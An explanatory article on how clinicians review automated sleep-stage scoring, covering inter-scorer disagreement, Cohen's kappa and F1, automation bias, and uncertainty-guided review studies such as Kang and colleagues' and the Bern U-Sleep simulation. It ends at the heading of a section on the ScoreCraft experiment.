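# Clinician review of automated medical scoring: correction, personalisation and overfitting to a scorer's style

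## Why clinicians review automated scores, and how agreement is measured

Automated medical scoring uses software to turn a recording, an image or a description of symptoms into the labels, counts or diagnoses that a clinician would otherwise produce by hand. Such programs now score sleep recordings, mark suspicious areas on mammograms and draft diagnoses. In most settings a clinician still checks the output, changes what looks wrong and takes responsibility for the result. The value of this check depends on how good the clinician's own judgement is, which is hard to establish, and on how seeing the software's answer affects that judgement.

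Sleep medicine offers unusually good evidence on both points. Researchers have repeatedly asked six, ten or twelve experts to score the same nights of sleep, so they can measure how far the experts differ and in which direction.

### From the recording to the signed report

The main test in a sleep laboratory is polysomnography (PSG), an overnight recording of brain waves, eye movements, muscle tone, breathing and other signals. *Sleep and Aging. A Polysomnographic Follow‐Up Study, Some 40 Years Later* used a typical full set of sensors: six channels of electroencephalogram (EEG, the electrical activity of the brain), two channels each for eye movements and chin muscle tone, and sensors for airflow, breathing effort, snoring, blood oxygen, heart rhythm, leg movements and body position. Each eight-hour recording contained 960 epochs, the 30-second stretches that sleep medicine uses as its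 unit of counting.

After the night, a scorer (the technologist or physician who labels a recording by hand) assigns every epoch one of five stages: Wake; N1, the drowsy passage into sleep; N2, which takes up the largest part of most nights; N3, deep sleep with large, slow brain waves; and REM, or rapid-eye-movement sleep. The scorer follows rules from a manual of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM). The scorer also marks shorter events, including pauses in breathing, leg movements and arousals, which are abrupt shifts of the EEG to faster frequencies that last at least three seconds and often leave no memory of waking. Scoring takes one and a half to two hours per recording, according to *Emerging challenges in the transition from manual to automated sleep scoring* (Penzel and Salanitro, 2025).

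The physician rarely goes through all of this again. In the process described in *Modeling the Impact of Inter-Rater Disagreement on Sleep Statistics* (van Gorp, van Gilst and colleagues, 2023), the physician receives a report with a hypnogram (a chart of sleep stages across the night) and statistics such as total sleep time, time in each stage and the delay before sleep began. The physician interprets these figures alongside the patient's complaints and signs the report.

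Software is used at the scoring step. In *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model*, ten technologists from seven sleep centres ran the automatic analysis in their scoring program, then inspected and corrected its labels. The researchers chose this order because it matches common clinical practice.

Opinions differ on whether clinicians still need to correct automated sleep scores. Phan and Mikkelsen (2021), in *Automatic Sleep Staging of EEG Signals*, considered sleep staging basically solved for healthy people's PSGs, though the systems they reviewed did worse on recordings from patients with sleep disorders. Bakker, Ross and colleagues (2022), in *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*, went further and concluded that physicians could interpret the output of one program, Somnolyzer, without adjusting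 it manually. Several of them work for Philips, which makes the program. Penzel and Salanitro are more cautious, discussing a comparison at a single sleep centre in which two experienced scorers agreed well with each other but unexpectedly poorly with the software. The possible reasons they list include local "flavors" of scoring, small differences in electrodes and equipment, and patients unlike those in the training data. A laboratory cannot easily tell which of these problems it will have before it buys a program.

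Independent testing gives laboratories somewhat better evidence of how well scoring software performs. The AASM's Autoscoring Certification Program, which opened in 2026, compares software with a panel of 14 technologists on more than 140 recordings, covering sleep stages, arousals, breathing events and leg movements. EnsoSleep 8.3 received the first full certification in October 2026. The academy set up the programme because clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration establishes only that a product is substantially equivalent to an existing device, and manufacturers tend to support their applications with their own data. Certification shows that software performs about as well as human scorers across a large sample, but not which epochs of a particular recording are wrong, so a technologist still reviews the scoring.

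### No error-free answer key

Sleep stages are categories that people defined for scoring by eye, so there is no more exact method to check the scores against, as there is when a laboratory checks a quick blood test against a slower chemical method. Every reference standard, meaning the labels against which researchers judge a scorer or a model, therefore comes from human scoring. Some researchers use one scorer's labels. Those with more resources combine several scorers' labels into a consensus, by majority vote or by giving more weight to scorers who usually agree with the group.

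Having many people score the same night shows how unreliable a single scorer's labels can be. Bakker and colleagues compared scorings of 95 recordings in three datasets. All scorers agreed on 46% of epochs in the dataset with six scorers, 38% with nine and 32% with twelve. Some of this decline is inevitable because each additional scorer may disagree with the others. They found that the percentage of unanimous epochs closely followed 98 × n^(−0.44), where n is the number of scorers. By this formula, two scorers would agree on about 72% of epochs and 24 scorers on fewer than 25%.

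Actual agreement can differ from the curve. In *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project* (Nikkonen, Somaskandhan and colleagues, 2023), ten scorers from seven centres labelled 50 recordings and agreed unanimously on 48% of epochs, whereas the formula gives about 36%. Unanimity is a strict test, because a single dissenter breaks it. The average scorer in the same project matched the majority label on 86% of epochs. *The American Academy of Sleep Medicine inter-scorer reliability program* (Rosenberg and Van Hout, 2013) reported a similar figure, 82.6%, for more than 2,500 scorers who labelled short fragments of recordings.

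Scorers disagree most about N1, the stage between waking and established sleep. All ten of Nikkonen and colleagues' scorers agreed on only 4.3% of the epochs that the majority scored as N1. Scorers recognise the start of N1 largely by the fading of the alpha rhythm, a brain wave typical of relaxed wakefulness with closed eyes. This rhythm varies from person to person, and about one person in ten does not show it. N1 also tends to come in short runs, so a large share of its epochs are next to a change of stage.

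Changes of stage are difficult to score because an epoch can begin in N2 and end in N3, yet the scorer must give it one label. Two scorers can agree on exactly when the stage changed and still choose different labels. Anderer, Ross and colleagues (2023), in *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep for polysomnography*, show an epoch from a 76-year-old man with sleep apnoea who was just falling asleep when shallow breathing caused an arousal. Seven of twelve experts scored it N2, four N1 and one Wake. However, Nikkonen and colleagues did not think that stage changes and the scarcity of N1 fully explained the poor agreement on N1, and they concluded that it is inherently harder to score. Van Gorp and colleagues point out that scorers may also disagree about a whole series of epochs, which one labels N3 and another labels N2.

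### Slips and scorer style

Two scorers can differ because one of them pressed the wrong key or lost concentration at epoch 700, or because they habitually settle doubtful cases in different ways. Over a whole night, slips in opposite directions should roughly cancel out, but habitual differences add up.

The differences between scorers' totals in Nikkonen and colleagues' project seem to reflect habit. Across the same 50 recordings, one scorer marked 987 minutes of N1 and another marked 3,023, while the N3 totals ranged from about 2,659 to 6,373 minutes. Inattention seems unlikely to produce a threefold difference. Differences can be just as large for a single patient. Anderer and colleagues found that the twelve scorings of the 76-year-old man ranged from 23.5 to 134 minutes of N1 and from 0 to 67 minutes of N3. Depending on the scoring, a physician would conclude that the man had no deep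 sleep or more than an hour of it.

Scorer style is a scorer's consistent way of settling ambiguous cases, such as marking many brief arousals or few. In *Reliability of the American Academy of Sleep Medicine rules*, Younes, Kuna and colleagues (2018) asked ten technologists to score 70 recordings and measured by computer how much slow-wave activity the epochs contained. The manual requires slow waves in at least a fifth of the epoch, or six seconds, before a scorer may call it N3, but technologists assigned N3 at anything from 3 to 17 seconds. Nikkonen and colleagues suggest one reason is that some scorers measure the length of each slow wave while others go by the general look of the epoch. Scorers also seem to pick up style from their colleagues, since pairs from the same centre agreed best in Nikkonen and colleagues' project and in all three of Bakker and colleagues' datasets.

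In an earlier experiment, reported in *Staging Sleep in Polysomnograms* (Younes, Raneri and Hanly, 2016), two experienced technologists scored 56 recordings, edited their own scoring months later, and also edited the same automatic scoring, which made six versions of every night. According to the summary by Bakker and colleagues, all six versions agreed on 66% of epochs. Equivocal epochs, which have features of more than one stage, accounted for 82% of the disagreements, and few came from error or scorer bias. This does not rule out an effect of style, because style can influence how a scorer labels equivocal epochs, and two technologists are too few to show the range that ten or twelve do. The technologists also sometimes changed their minds about an epoch when they saw it again, or kept a software label that differed from the one they had chosen themselves, which neither slips nor style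 can explain.

### Cohen's kappa

The plain percentage of matching labels has a weakness as a measure of agreement, because two people who assigned stages at random would match some of the time. Cohen's kappa removes this part. It divides the agreement that two scorers achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

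Suppose two scorers agree on 82% of epochs and chance alone would give 30% agreement. Kappa is then (0.82 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.52 / 0.70, or about 0.74. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" and anything higher as "almost perfect".

The chance figure comes from how often each scorer uses each stage. For each of the five stages, the two scorers' shares are multiplied together, and the five products are then added. If both scorers used the stages in the proportions of Nikkonen and colleagues' majority scoring (43% N2, 19% REM, 18% N3, 12% Wake and 7% N1), they would agree by chance on about 28% of epochs.

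The correction matters most for rare events. In *Temporal and sleep stage‐dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events*, scorers agreed on 94% of seconds about whether a breathing event was under way, which sounds excellent. Kappa was 0.32. Most seconds of the night contain no event, so scorers who mark very little will agree nearly everywhere without agreeing on the events themselves. (With more than two scorers, researchers use an extension called Fleiss' kappa, as they did here.)

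For sleep stages, the review *Polysomnography in Transition* reports the results of a 2022 meta-analysis of 11 studies. These results appear below with those from two of the multi-scorer projects.

| Stage | Meta-analysis, in *Polysomnography in Transition* | Nikkonen and colleagues, 10 scorers | Bakker and colleagues, 12 scorers, average of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
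| Wake | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| N1 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| N2 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| N3 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| REM | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.84 |

Differences between the columns deserve little weight, since the patients, number of scorers and method of calculation vary, but N1 has the lowest agreement in every column. Some studies fall well outside this range. Three raters in *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* reached 0.93 for sleep stages. In *Refining sleep staging accuracy*, Ganglberger, Nasiri and colleagues (2024) found agreement of only 0.60 to 0.64 between three certified technologists scoring home recordings with a single EEG channel, even though they worked in the same laboratory.

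A high kappa between two scorers does not prove that they are accurate. In Bakker and colleagues' twelve-scorer dataset, the two scorers who agreed best had a kappa of 0.78 with each other, but one of them reached only 0.64 with the consensus, the second-lowest value in the group. The researchers suspect that colleagues had come to interpret the rules in a shared way that differed from everyone else's.

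### Precision, recall and F1

For events such as arousals, a laboratory often wants to know whether a scorer marks too many or too few, and kappa does not show this. Precision is the share of marked events that are real, and recall is the share of real events that are marked. In practice, an event counts as real if it is in the reference standard.

If the reference scorer marks 20 arousals in an hour of sleep and the software marks 25, with 16 in common, precision is 16/25, or 0.64, and recall is 16/20, or 0.80. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80), or 0.71. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two components, so a program cannot get a good F1 score by marking everything as an arousal.

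A more generous scorer might mark 30 arousals in the same hour, 22 of which coincide with the software's 25. With this scorer as the reference standard, precision rises to 0.88, recall falls to 0.73, and F1 rises to 0.80, even though the software's output is unchanged.

The same thing happened with real recordings. When Bakker and colleagues compared Somnolyzer with the consensus for N3 (deep sleep), recall was 92% and precision 60% in one dataset, 83% and 81% in the next, and 66% and 92% in the last. The same program therefore appears too liberal with deep sleep in the first dataset and too strict in the last. The researchers attribute most of this swing to differences between the people who scored the reference. An F1 score is hard to interpret without a description of those people.

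### Ways of reviewing, and ways of adapting

A laboratory can organise its review in several ways. The technologist may check every epoch with the software's labels in view. This could catch any error, but it takes the most time of any review that starts from the software's labels, and the technologist sees an answer before forming an opinion. The technologist may instead check only selected epochs, usually those where the model's probabilities are most evenly divided, but this leaves wrong labels in place when the model gave them a high probability. Or the technologist may score unaided and look at the software's labels afterwards. This keeps the first judgement independent but saves no scoring time, so it suits research and second opinions better than routine work.

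None of these arrangements ensures that a correction improves the scoring. In the largest of Bakker and colleagues' datasets, Somnolyzer's average kappa with the consensus was 0.78, while individual technologists averaged 0.69. A technologist who edits such output will remove some plain mistakes but may also replace defensible labels with personally preferred ones, so that the edited night again reflects one person's style. In research, if ten technologists all start from the same automatic draft, as they did for *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model*, some of their later agreement may come from the draft.

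Corrections can also be used for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data. Adapting a model to a patient means fitting it to that person's signals, such as an unusual or missing alpha rhythm. Adapting it to a scorer means fitting it to one person's labels, so that its output resembles that person's scoring. Adapting it to a laboratory means fitting it to one site's equipment, patients and scoring conventions. People call all three personalisation, but the dangers differ. A model trained on one technologist's labels can overfit to the scorer, meaning it learns that technologist's habits as if they were facts about the patient.

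### Automation bias and reasonable reliance

The other worry about review is that the clinician changes too little. *Automation bias*, a systematic review centred on healthcare (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), defines automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automation. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the standard longer definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This bias leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, the user misses a problem because the software did not flag it, as when a technologist passes over an arousal that the program left unmarked. In a commission error, the user follows wrong advice, for example by leaving an N3 label on an epoch with hardly any slow waves.

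According to Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), automation complacency arises when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A technologist who corrects last night's scoring while watching tonight's patients would be in that position.

Clinicians can rely on software too little as well as too much. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, distinguished misuse, which is over-reliance on automation, from disuse, which is neglecting automation that would have helped. A technologist who rechecks every obvious epoch of REM sleep from scratch spends time that would be better spent on the doubtful epochs.

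Prescribing alerts can both prevent and cause errors. Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, gave participants prescribing tasks with correct alerts, incorrect alerts or no alerts. Correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones increased them by 86.6%. When the software failed to warn of a dangerous prescription, participants missed 28.7% more errors than people who worked without it. Assuming that cases with correct and incorrect alerts have the same unaided error rate, alerts could be wrong in four out of ten cases without increasing total errors. A hospital that tracked only the total could therefore miss the bias even while errors fell.

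A test for automation bias compares people's accuracy on the cases where the software is wrong with how accurate they would have been on those cases without it. Reliance is reasonable when the tool is usually right and the user still catches its mistakes about as often as an unaided colleague would. This comparison is difficult in sleep scoring because there is no definitive set of correct scores. A technologist who accepts the software's N2 on an epoch that four good scorers out of twelve would call N1 has not clearly made an error, and on average 28% of the epochs in Younes and colleagues' recordings were equivocal. Evidence of automation bias is more convincing when researchers plant labels that no competent scorer would defend, or also have the same recordings scored without assistance.

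## Sending the least certain epochs to a clinician

A program that gives only a stage for each epoch doesn't show the technologist where it might be wrong. Bechny, Monachino and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging AI and Clinical Practice* that checking its work can then take about as long as scoring the night by hand. Uncertainty-guided review is meant to save that time by having the clinician check only the model's least certain outputs.

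Most scoring models already calculate a probability for each of the five stages before they output a label. In a neural network, the last step, softmax, turns the raw outputs into five positive numbers that add up to 1. The program labels the epoch with the most probable stage and combines the five probabilities into one uncertainty score. It then lists the epochs whose score passes a limit. For each one, the clinician looks at the epoch and the signals before and after it, then chooses a stage. Some designs also fine-tune the model on these corrections.

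### From five probabilities to one score

Kang, DeYoung and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support*, used Shannon entropy, a measure from information theory:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of stage i, and the sum runs over the five stages. Entropy is 0 bits when one stage has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, when all five stages are equally likely.

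Suppose the model gives one epoch probabilities of 0.90 for N2, 0.05 for N3, 0.03 for N1 and 0.01 each for Wake and REM. The five entropy terms are 0.137, 0.216, 0.152, 0.066 and 0.066, which add up to 0.64 bits. Another epoch gets 0.45 for N1, 0.40 for N2, 0.10 for Wake, 0.03 for REM and 0.02 for N3. Its terms are 0.518, 0.529, 0.332, 0.152 and 0.113, which add up to 1.64 bits. Kang and colleagues set the limit at 1 bit, the entropy of an even split between two stages, so the clinician would see only the second epoch.

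The epoch with the highest entropy is not always the one most likely to be mislabelled. An epoch split 0.55 to 0.45 between two stages has 0.99 bits of entropy and narrowly misses review. An epoch with 0.80 for one stage and 0.05 for each of the other four has 1.12 bits and goes on the review list. If the probabilities are accurate, the first label has a 45% chance of being wrong and the second has a 20% chance.

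This may be why simpler scores did slightly better than entropy in *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model*, a Finnish and Icelandic study of a model called aSAGA. The researchers compared entropy with four other scores, including the probability of the leading stage and its margin over the runner-up. Using recordings from 56 people with sleep apnoea, each scored by five technologists, they tested how many of the model's disagreements with the majority fell among its most uncertain epochs. When they selected the most uncertain 40% of epochs, the other four scores captured more than 80% of the disagreements, and entropy captured somewhat fewer. When they selected less than 10%, the choice of score made little difference. The uncertain epochs were left out of the calculation and nobody rescored them, so the result shows only how well uncertainty identifies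 the model's disagreements with the majority.

A laboratory must also decide how many epochs to send. Sending a fixed percentage of every night makes the clinician's workload predictable, but it includes epochs that were never in doubt when sleep is calm and leaves out many doubtful ones when sleep is broken. With a fixed uncertainty threshold, the number varies with the recording. In Kang and colleagues' study, the 1-bit threshold selected 18% of one healthy person's epochs and 81% of the epochs from a patient with severe sleep apnoea.

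Bechny and colleagues found that thresholds worked clearly better than fixed percentages. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that an epoch on which the model and physician disagree gets a higher uncertainty score than one on which they agree. Guessing would give 0.5. When the score was based on the probability of the most likely stage, thresholds reached 0.77 to 0.82 on three sets of recordings, compared with 0.59 to 0.61 for fixed percentages.

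A single threshold works reliably only if a model's probabilities mean the same thing on every kind of recording. The aSAGA researchers trained their model on standard laboratory signals, then applied it to recordings from forehead electrodes that people had put on at home. The model classed a median of 10.3% of epochs as uncertain, compared with 2.4% when the researchers applied the same threshold to the votes of ten human scorers. They suspect that the unfamiliar signals made the model's probabilities less decisive, and they suggest letting technologists adjust the threshold for each recording.

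Designs also differ in what the reviewer sees. Kang and colleagues showed the technician the software's labels for the epochs below the threshold but hid them for the epochs under review. The program in *Evaluation of Automated Hypnogram Analysis on Multi-Scored Polysomnographies* instead shows two stages with their likelihoods when their probabilities are similar. Its developers also planned guidelines that would let an expert settle a long doubtful stretch by scoring only a few of its epochs. This approach is probably quicker, but it exposes the reviewer to the software's suggestions. *World of ScoreCraft* tested the influence of such suggestions directly.

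### A review by a real technician

The abstract of Kang and colleagues' paper reports that, in 20 sleep studies, kappa was on average 0.28 higher than with automation alone, and scoring took 60% less time than full manual review. The figures for the individual recordings show that the gain in kappa did not come from the technician's work.

The researchers trained a model on 20 recordings to score sleep from a single EEG channel, and tested it on 20 others. A registered technician then rescored the epochs with uncertainty above 1 bit. The technician could see the full PSG, but not the original manual scoring or the software's label for the epoch. For a best case, the researchers also copied the original manual labels into the same epochs. Average agreement with the manual scoring over the 20 test recordings was as follows:

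| Version of the scoring | Mean kappa |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.55 |
| Technician rescored the uncertain epochs | 0.54 |
| Technician's review, limited to clinically important choices | 0.64 |
| Original manual labels copied into the uncertain epochs | 0.83 |

Only the copied labels produce a gain of 0.28. The technician's review raised kappa in 11 recordings, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in seven. The worst result was for the patient with 81% of epochs on the list. Kappa fell from 0.55 to 0.15 for this patient, although copied labels would have raised it to 0.95.

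Kang and colleagues called the result surprising and attributed it to the uncertainty of human scoring. The model had trouble with the same distinctions that divide human scorers, such as Wake against N1, so its list included many epochs on which two people would often disagree. They then limited the review to distinctions that matter clinically, such as REM against N3, and the mean rose to 0.64. This is encouraging, but they introduced the restriction after seeing the disappointing result, so it needs to be tested on new recordings.

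The time saving is more believable, though it appears only in the abstract. The technician took 27 minutes per recording on average, so if that was a 60% saving, a full review would take a little over an hour. The list covered about 25% of the night in the ten healthy people and 55% in the ten with sleep apnoea. Sleep laboratories mostly see patients, so they would probably save less than the 60% reported for this mixed group.

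### The simulation at Bern

Bechny and colleagues had far more recordings. Inselspital, the university hospital in Bern, supplied 8,832 from 2000 to 2021, covering patients of all ages and a wide range of sleep disorders. The scoring model was U-Sleep, a neural network that needs only one EEG channel and one eye-movement channel. The team trained it on 19,578 recordings from 13 public databases and then fine-tuned it on 4,245 from Bern. More than 50 physicians had scored the Bern recordings, one per recording.

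The team kept the scoring of two senior physicians out of the training data and used it for the main test. One had scored 1,966 recordings and the other 1,972. The test resembles the situation of a clinic that buys a program and has its own physician check the output.

Neural networks are often overconfident, so labels given a probability of 0.95, for example, are wrong more than 5% of the time. The team therefore trained a second, much smaller network to estimate how far to trust U-Sleep on each epoch. Its training target was the probability that U-Sleep had given to the stage the physician chose. If U-Sleep gave 0.70 to N2 and 0.25 to N3, the target was 0.70 when the physician had scored N2 and 0.25 when the physician had scored N3. The confidence network thus learned to give low values to the kinds of epoch that U-Sleep tends to score wrongly. On a new recording, which has no physician's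 labels, it estimates the value from U-Sleep's probabilities, its chosen stage and some of its internal features, both for the epoch itself and for the epochs around it.

On 423 test recordings scored by physicians from the training group, the confidence network reached an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.77 for the probability of the leading stage. Its advantage was much smaller for the two new physicians (0.86 against 0.82 for one, and 0.83 against 0.81 for the other). The confidence network may therefore have partly learned how the Bern training physicians score, rather than how difficult the signals are. A laboratory elsewhere might lose little by using the probability of the leading stage, which is simpler.

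Before any review, U-Sleep's median kappa per recording was 0.79 with one senior physician and 0.74 with the other. The team then worked out how many epochs would need review to reach a given kappa over all epochs together.

| Test recordings | Kappa 0.80 | Kappa 0.85 | Kappa 0.90 | Kappa 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First senior physician (1,966) | 2.3% | 9.1% | 18.8% | 32.9% |
| Second senior physician (1,972) | 8.3% | 17.3% | 29.0% | 44.0% |
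| Physicians from the training group (423) | 7.6% | 15.7% | 25.6% | 41.5% |

In an eight-hour night, sending 29% of epochs to a clinician means 278 epochs to review. In the team's comparison, an earlier method needed about 35% to reach the same kappa of 0.90.

These figures come from a simulated review, in which no physician rescored any epochs. For each epoch below a confidence limit, the researchers replaced U-Sleep's label with the physician's original label if the two differed. Agreement could only rise, because the original labels were correct by definition.

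The software therefore cannot influence the simulated reviewer, because the senior physicians scored these nights by hand without seeing a U-Sleep hypnogram. A physician who reviews U-Sleep's output might accept a plausible but wrong stage, and might also disagree with their own earlier scoring, as technologists have done when they rescored the same epochs months later.

The results table allows a rough estimate of how much this assumption matters. U-Sleep's labels matched the second physician's on 80.7% of epochs, and replacing the labels on the least certain 19.0% raised the match to 90%. Roughly half of the replaced labels must therefore have been right already, so a real reviewer would improve agreement only by matching the reference on more than about half of these epochs. A reviewer who matched it on 70% of them would bring the total to about 84%, rather than 90%. One who matched it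 on fewer than half would reduce agreement, which would explain what happened in seven of Kang and colleagues' recordings.

The simulation also counts agreement with one physician as success. Bechny and colleagues describe their aim as alignment with the responsible physician's "scoring taste". That is sensible for a clinic where one physician signs every report and wants the scoring done in a familiar way. But closer agreement does not show that the scoring became more accurate, because the physician's habits and mistakes are counted as correct. A kappa of 0.90 is well above the 0.76 or so that Bechny and colleagues cite for agreement between human scorers, so a competent colleague who scored the same nights unaided would probably do worse on this test than the simulated review.

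The Bern figures are best read as an upper limit on the benefit of review, and as good evidence that the uncertainty scores find disagreements. In every diagnosis with enough patients to test, average confidence was about 0.2 lower on epochs where U-Sleep and the physician disagreed. The same was true of 76 children under six, whom U-Sleep scored much less well than adults. A recording's average confidence also correlated with U-Sleep's accuracy on it. In the two senior physicians' recordings, the correlation ranged from 0.58 to 0.81 depending on the diagnosis. A clinic could use that average confidence to pick out nights that need full manual scoring.

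The aSAGA researchers ended their 2024 paper by calling for prospective tests in real clinics, but none seems to have been done yet. *Fully-automated sleep staging* (2026) applied U-Sleep to people with Parkinson's disease or REM sleep behaviour disorder, in which the muscles fail to relax during REM and people act out their dreams. Its researchers propose that confidence values "could help identify recordings or segments warranting manual review", but they did not test this. They also propose using high confidence to select typical REM epochs for measuring muscle activity, a step that guidelines currently give to a human expert. The analysis would then leave out the uncertain epochs, and no clinician would review them.

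### Doubt that a reviewer can settle, and doubt that remains

Sending an epoch to a clinician makes most sense if the clinician has information that the model lacks. *Certainty about uncertainty in sleep staging* (Van Gorp, Huijben and colleagues, 2022) borrows a distinction from statistics and machine learning between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data and its measurement, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge about the data or the best model. An accompanying editorial, *Automated sleep staging algorithms*, explains that more training or more data may reduce epistemic uncertainty, but aleatoric uncertainty is fixed for a given measurement setup.

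Bechny and colleagues use the same two terms, but they class differences in how physicians interpret the scoring rules as epistemic, and therefore reducible in principle. They define aleatoric uncertainty as the natural variability of sleep. Their classification differs from common practice with biological signals, where researchers treat imperfect labels as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, according to the review *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*.

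The two classifications suit different tasks. If a model has to predict the label of an unnamed scorer, and half of all scorers would call the epoch N1 and half N2, more training data can't help it predict which label that scorer will choose, so the uncertainty is irreducible. If the model has to predict the label of one particular physician, examples of that physician's work could show which label they would choose, so the uncertainty is reducible. Clearer scoring rules might also reduce it. Bechny and colleagues' usage suits their aim of matching one physician, but it fits poorly with their statement that disagreement between scorers limits how well a model can perform by learning from their labels.

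How much a laboratory gains from a review depends on why the model is uncertain. If the model is unfamiliar with signals from a loose electrode, a technologist who sees that the electrode has come loose can resolve the uncertainty. When an epoch is halfway between N1 and N2, the technologist has to pick one, and the next technologist may pick the other. An entropy of 1.64 bits could come from either situation. The aSAGA researchers acknowledge that their model does not separate uncertainty due to poor signals from uncertainty due to conflicting labels in the training data.

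Much of the uncertainty in models' output seems to follow disagreement among human scorers. Bakker and colleagues compared their program's stage probabilities with the proportions of 6 to 12 scorers who chose each stage, and found an intra-class correlation (a measure of agreement between two sets of numbers) of 0.91. The overlap was weaker for the epochs that divided scorers most. Of the most disputed epochs, the aSAGA model identified 61% of those that at least one of the ten scorers had marked as uncertain and 54% of those that none had. The threshold was strict, so an epoch counted as disputed only if the scorers had used at least three different stages. The researchers set the limit at 0.6 on a score equal to 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, and an even split of ten scorers between two stages gives only 0.5.

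In 4TU.Health's *How these sleep scientists are embracing uncertainty* (2025), two of van Gorp's co-authors, Sebastiaan Overeem and Merel van Gilst of Eindhoven University of Technology, argue for showing physicians a hypnodensity graph because "there is information lurking in uncertainty". The graph displays the probability of every sleep stage through the night. A review that forces each doubtful epoch into one stage discards that information. When good scorers are evenly divided on an epoch, leaving the probabilities in the report may be more honest, and it takes none of a technologist's time.

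### Errors made with high confidence

The main weakness of uncertainty-guided review is that confident errors never reach the list, so the technologist's skill makes no difference to them.

Such errors were common in Kang and colleagues' study. Among epochs below the 1-bit threshold, the model labelled 34% of the original scorer's N3 epochs as N2. It also mislabelled 27% of the scorer's REM epochs and 40% of the N1 epochs. Entropy was also a poor guide to errors within some stages. Wrong N3 epochs averaged 0.85 bits, below the threshold. For N1, correct epochs had higher entropy on average than wrong ones (1.32 against 1.11 bits), so a technologist working down the list would have checked correct N1 labels while many wrong ones stayed off it.

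That model was modest and used a single EEG channel, and U-Sleep did better. Even so, Bechny and colleagues had to include nearly half of all epochs to find 90% of the disagreements with the physician, and up to 60% to find 95%. For the second senior physician, a simulated review of 37% of epochs still left 5% with a different label. Over an eight-hour night that is 48 epochs, all among those the confidence network rated most certain. Some may be the physician's errors, but with one scorer per recording there is no way to tell how many.

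A model can make confident errors on many epochs in a row. If it has learned to require more slow-wave activity for N3 than the local physician does, it will score a whole series of epochs as N2 with high probability. Unfamiliar signals can also cause confident errors, since a network may give a high probability to a stage when the input resembles nothing in its training data. A confidence network helps with the kinds of mistake that were frequent in its own training recordings, but it hasn't been trained to recognise new kinds.

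An uncertainty score also doesn't measure how an error would affect the diagnosis. Kang and colleagues note that a physician looking for narcolepsy needs reliable scoring of sleep onset and REM, while for sleep apnoea it may be enough to separate sleep from waking. A few high-confidence errors around sleep onset could change the measured delay before REM sleep, on which a diagnosis of narcolepsy may depend, while thirty uncertain choices between N1 and N2 in the middle of the night might change nothing that the physician uses. When narcolepsy is suspected, it would be safer to check the minutes around sleep onset regardless of the model's confidence.

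Bechny and colleagues describe a recording from a 44-year-old woman with excessive sleepiness in which U-Sleep disagreed with the physician during a brief high-confidence period about an hour and three quarters into the night. They note that the surrounding epochs had low confidence, so a reviewer checking them might have noticed the error too. This safeguard works only when confident errors occur near low-confidence epochs. A laboratory could also have a technologist score a small random sample of the epochs not sent for review, without seeing the automated labels. That would not find every confident error, but it would give an estimate of how many there are.

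Another possible remedy is to explain each label, so that a reviewer can see when the model based it on poor grounds. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) built such an interface in South Korea and described it in *A Clinical Decision Support System for Sleep Staging Tasks*. They began by interviewing ten technicians. The eight who had used automatic scoring said they preferred to delete its labels and score every epoch themselves. Five of the ten named the lack of explanations as the main barrier.

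The researchers then developed the display over two months of weekly meetings with one of these technicians. For an epoch the model scores as N2, the screen shows boxes around sleep spindles and K-complexes, the brief wave patterns typical of that stage. For N3, it marks each slow wave as a block, so the technician can count blocks instead of measuring waves. For Wake and N1, it shows the rise and fall of the alpha rhythm as a shaded area. An early version let users choose which patterns to display, but the technician objected that scoring an epoch usually takes five to ten seconds and colleagues would skip the extra step.

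The other nine technicians tested the interface on short stretches of EEG. Their average F1 score across stages was 61.3 with the explanations and 60.2 with the same labels alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The four technicians with less than five years' experience improved from 56.8 to 60.6 with the explanations. The model had mislabelled 121 of the 392 test epochs, and the technicians noticed these errors no more often with the explanations than without them. They corrected about 16% of the wrong labels in both conditions.

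Hwang and colleagues concluded that the explanations made the labels more convincing but did not show which ones were doubtful, and they suggested adding uncertainty to the display. That would help with labels the model was unsure of. For confident errors, the more promising result came from one technician who noticed that the model mistook sweat artefacts (slow drifts in the signal caused by perspiration) for the slow waves of deep sleep. From then on, the technician checked the marked waves in every epoch labelled N3, regardless of the model's confidence, and was able to distinguish deep sleep from sweat artefacts.

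## The ScoreCraft experiment: correct and incorrect suggestions to sleep technologists

The technicians in Hwang and colleagues' study left most of the model's wrong labels in place, but they might have made some of the same mistakes without the model. *World of ScoreCraft*, an experiment by Benedikt Holm of Reykjavik University and colleagues, tests automation bias better because the same technologists scored the same epochs with and without suggestions, some of which were deliberately wrong.

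### One hour of sleep, scored four times

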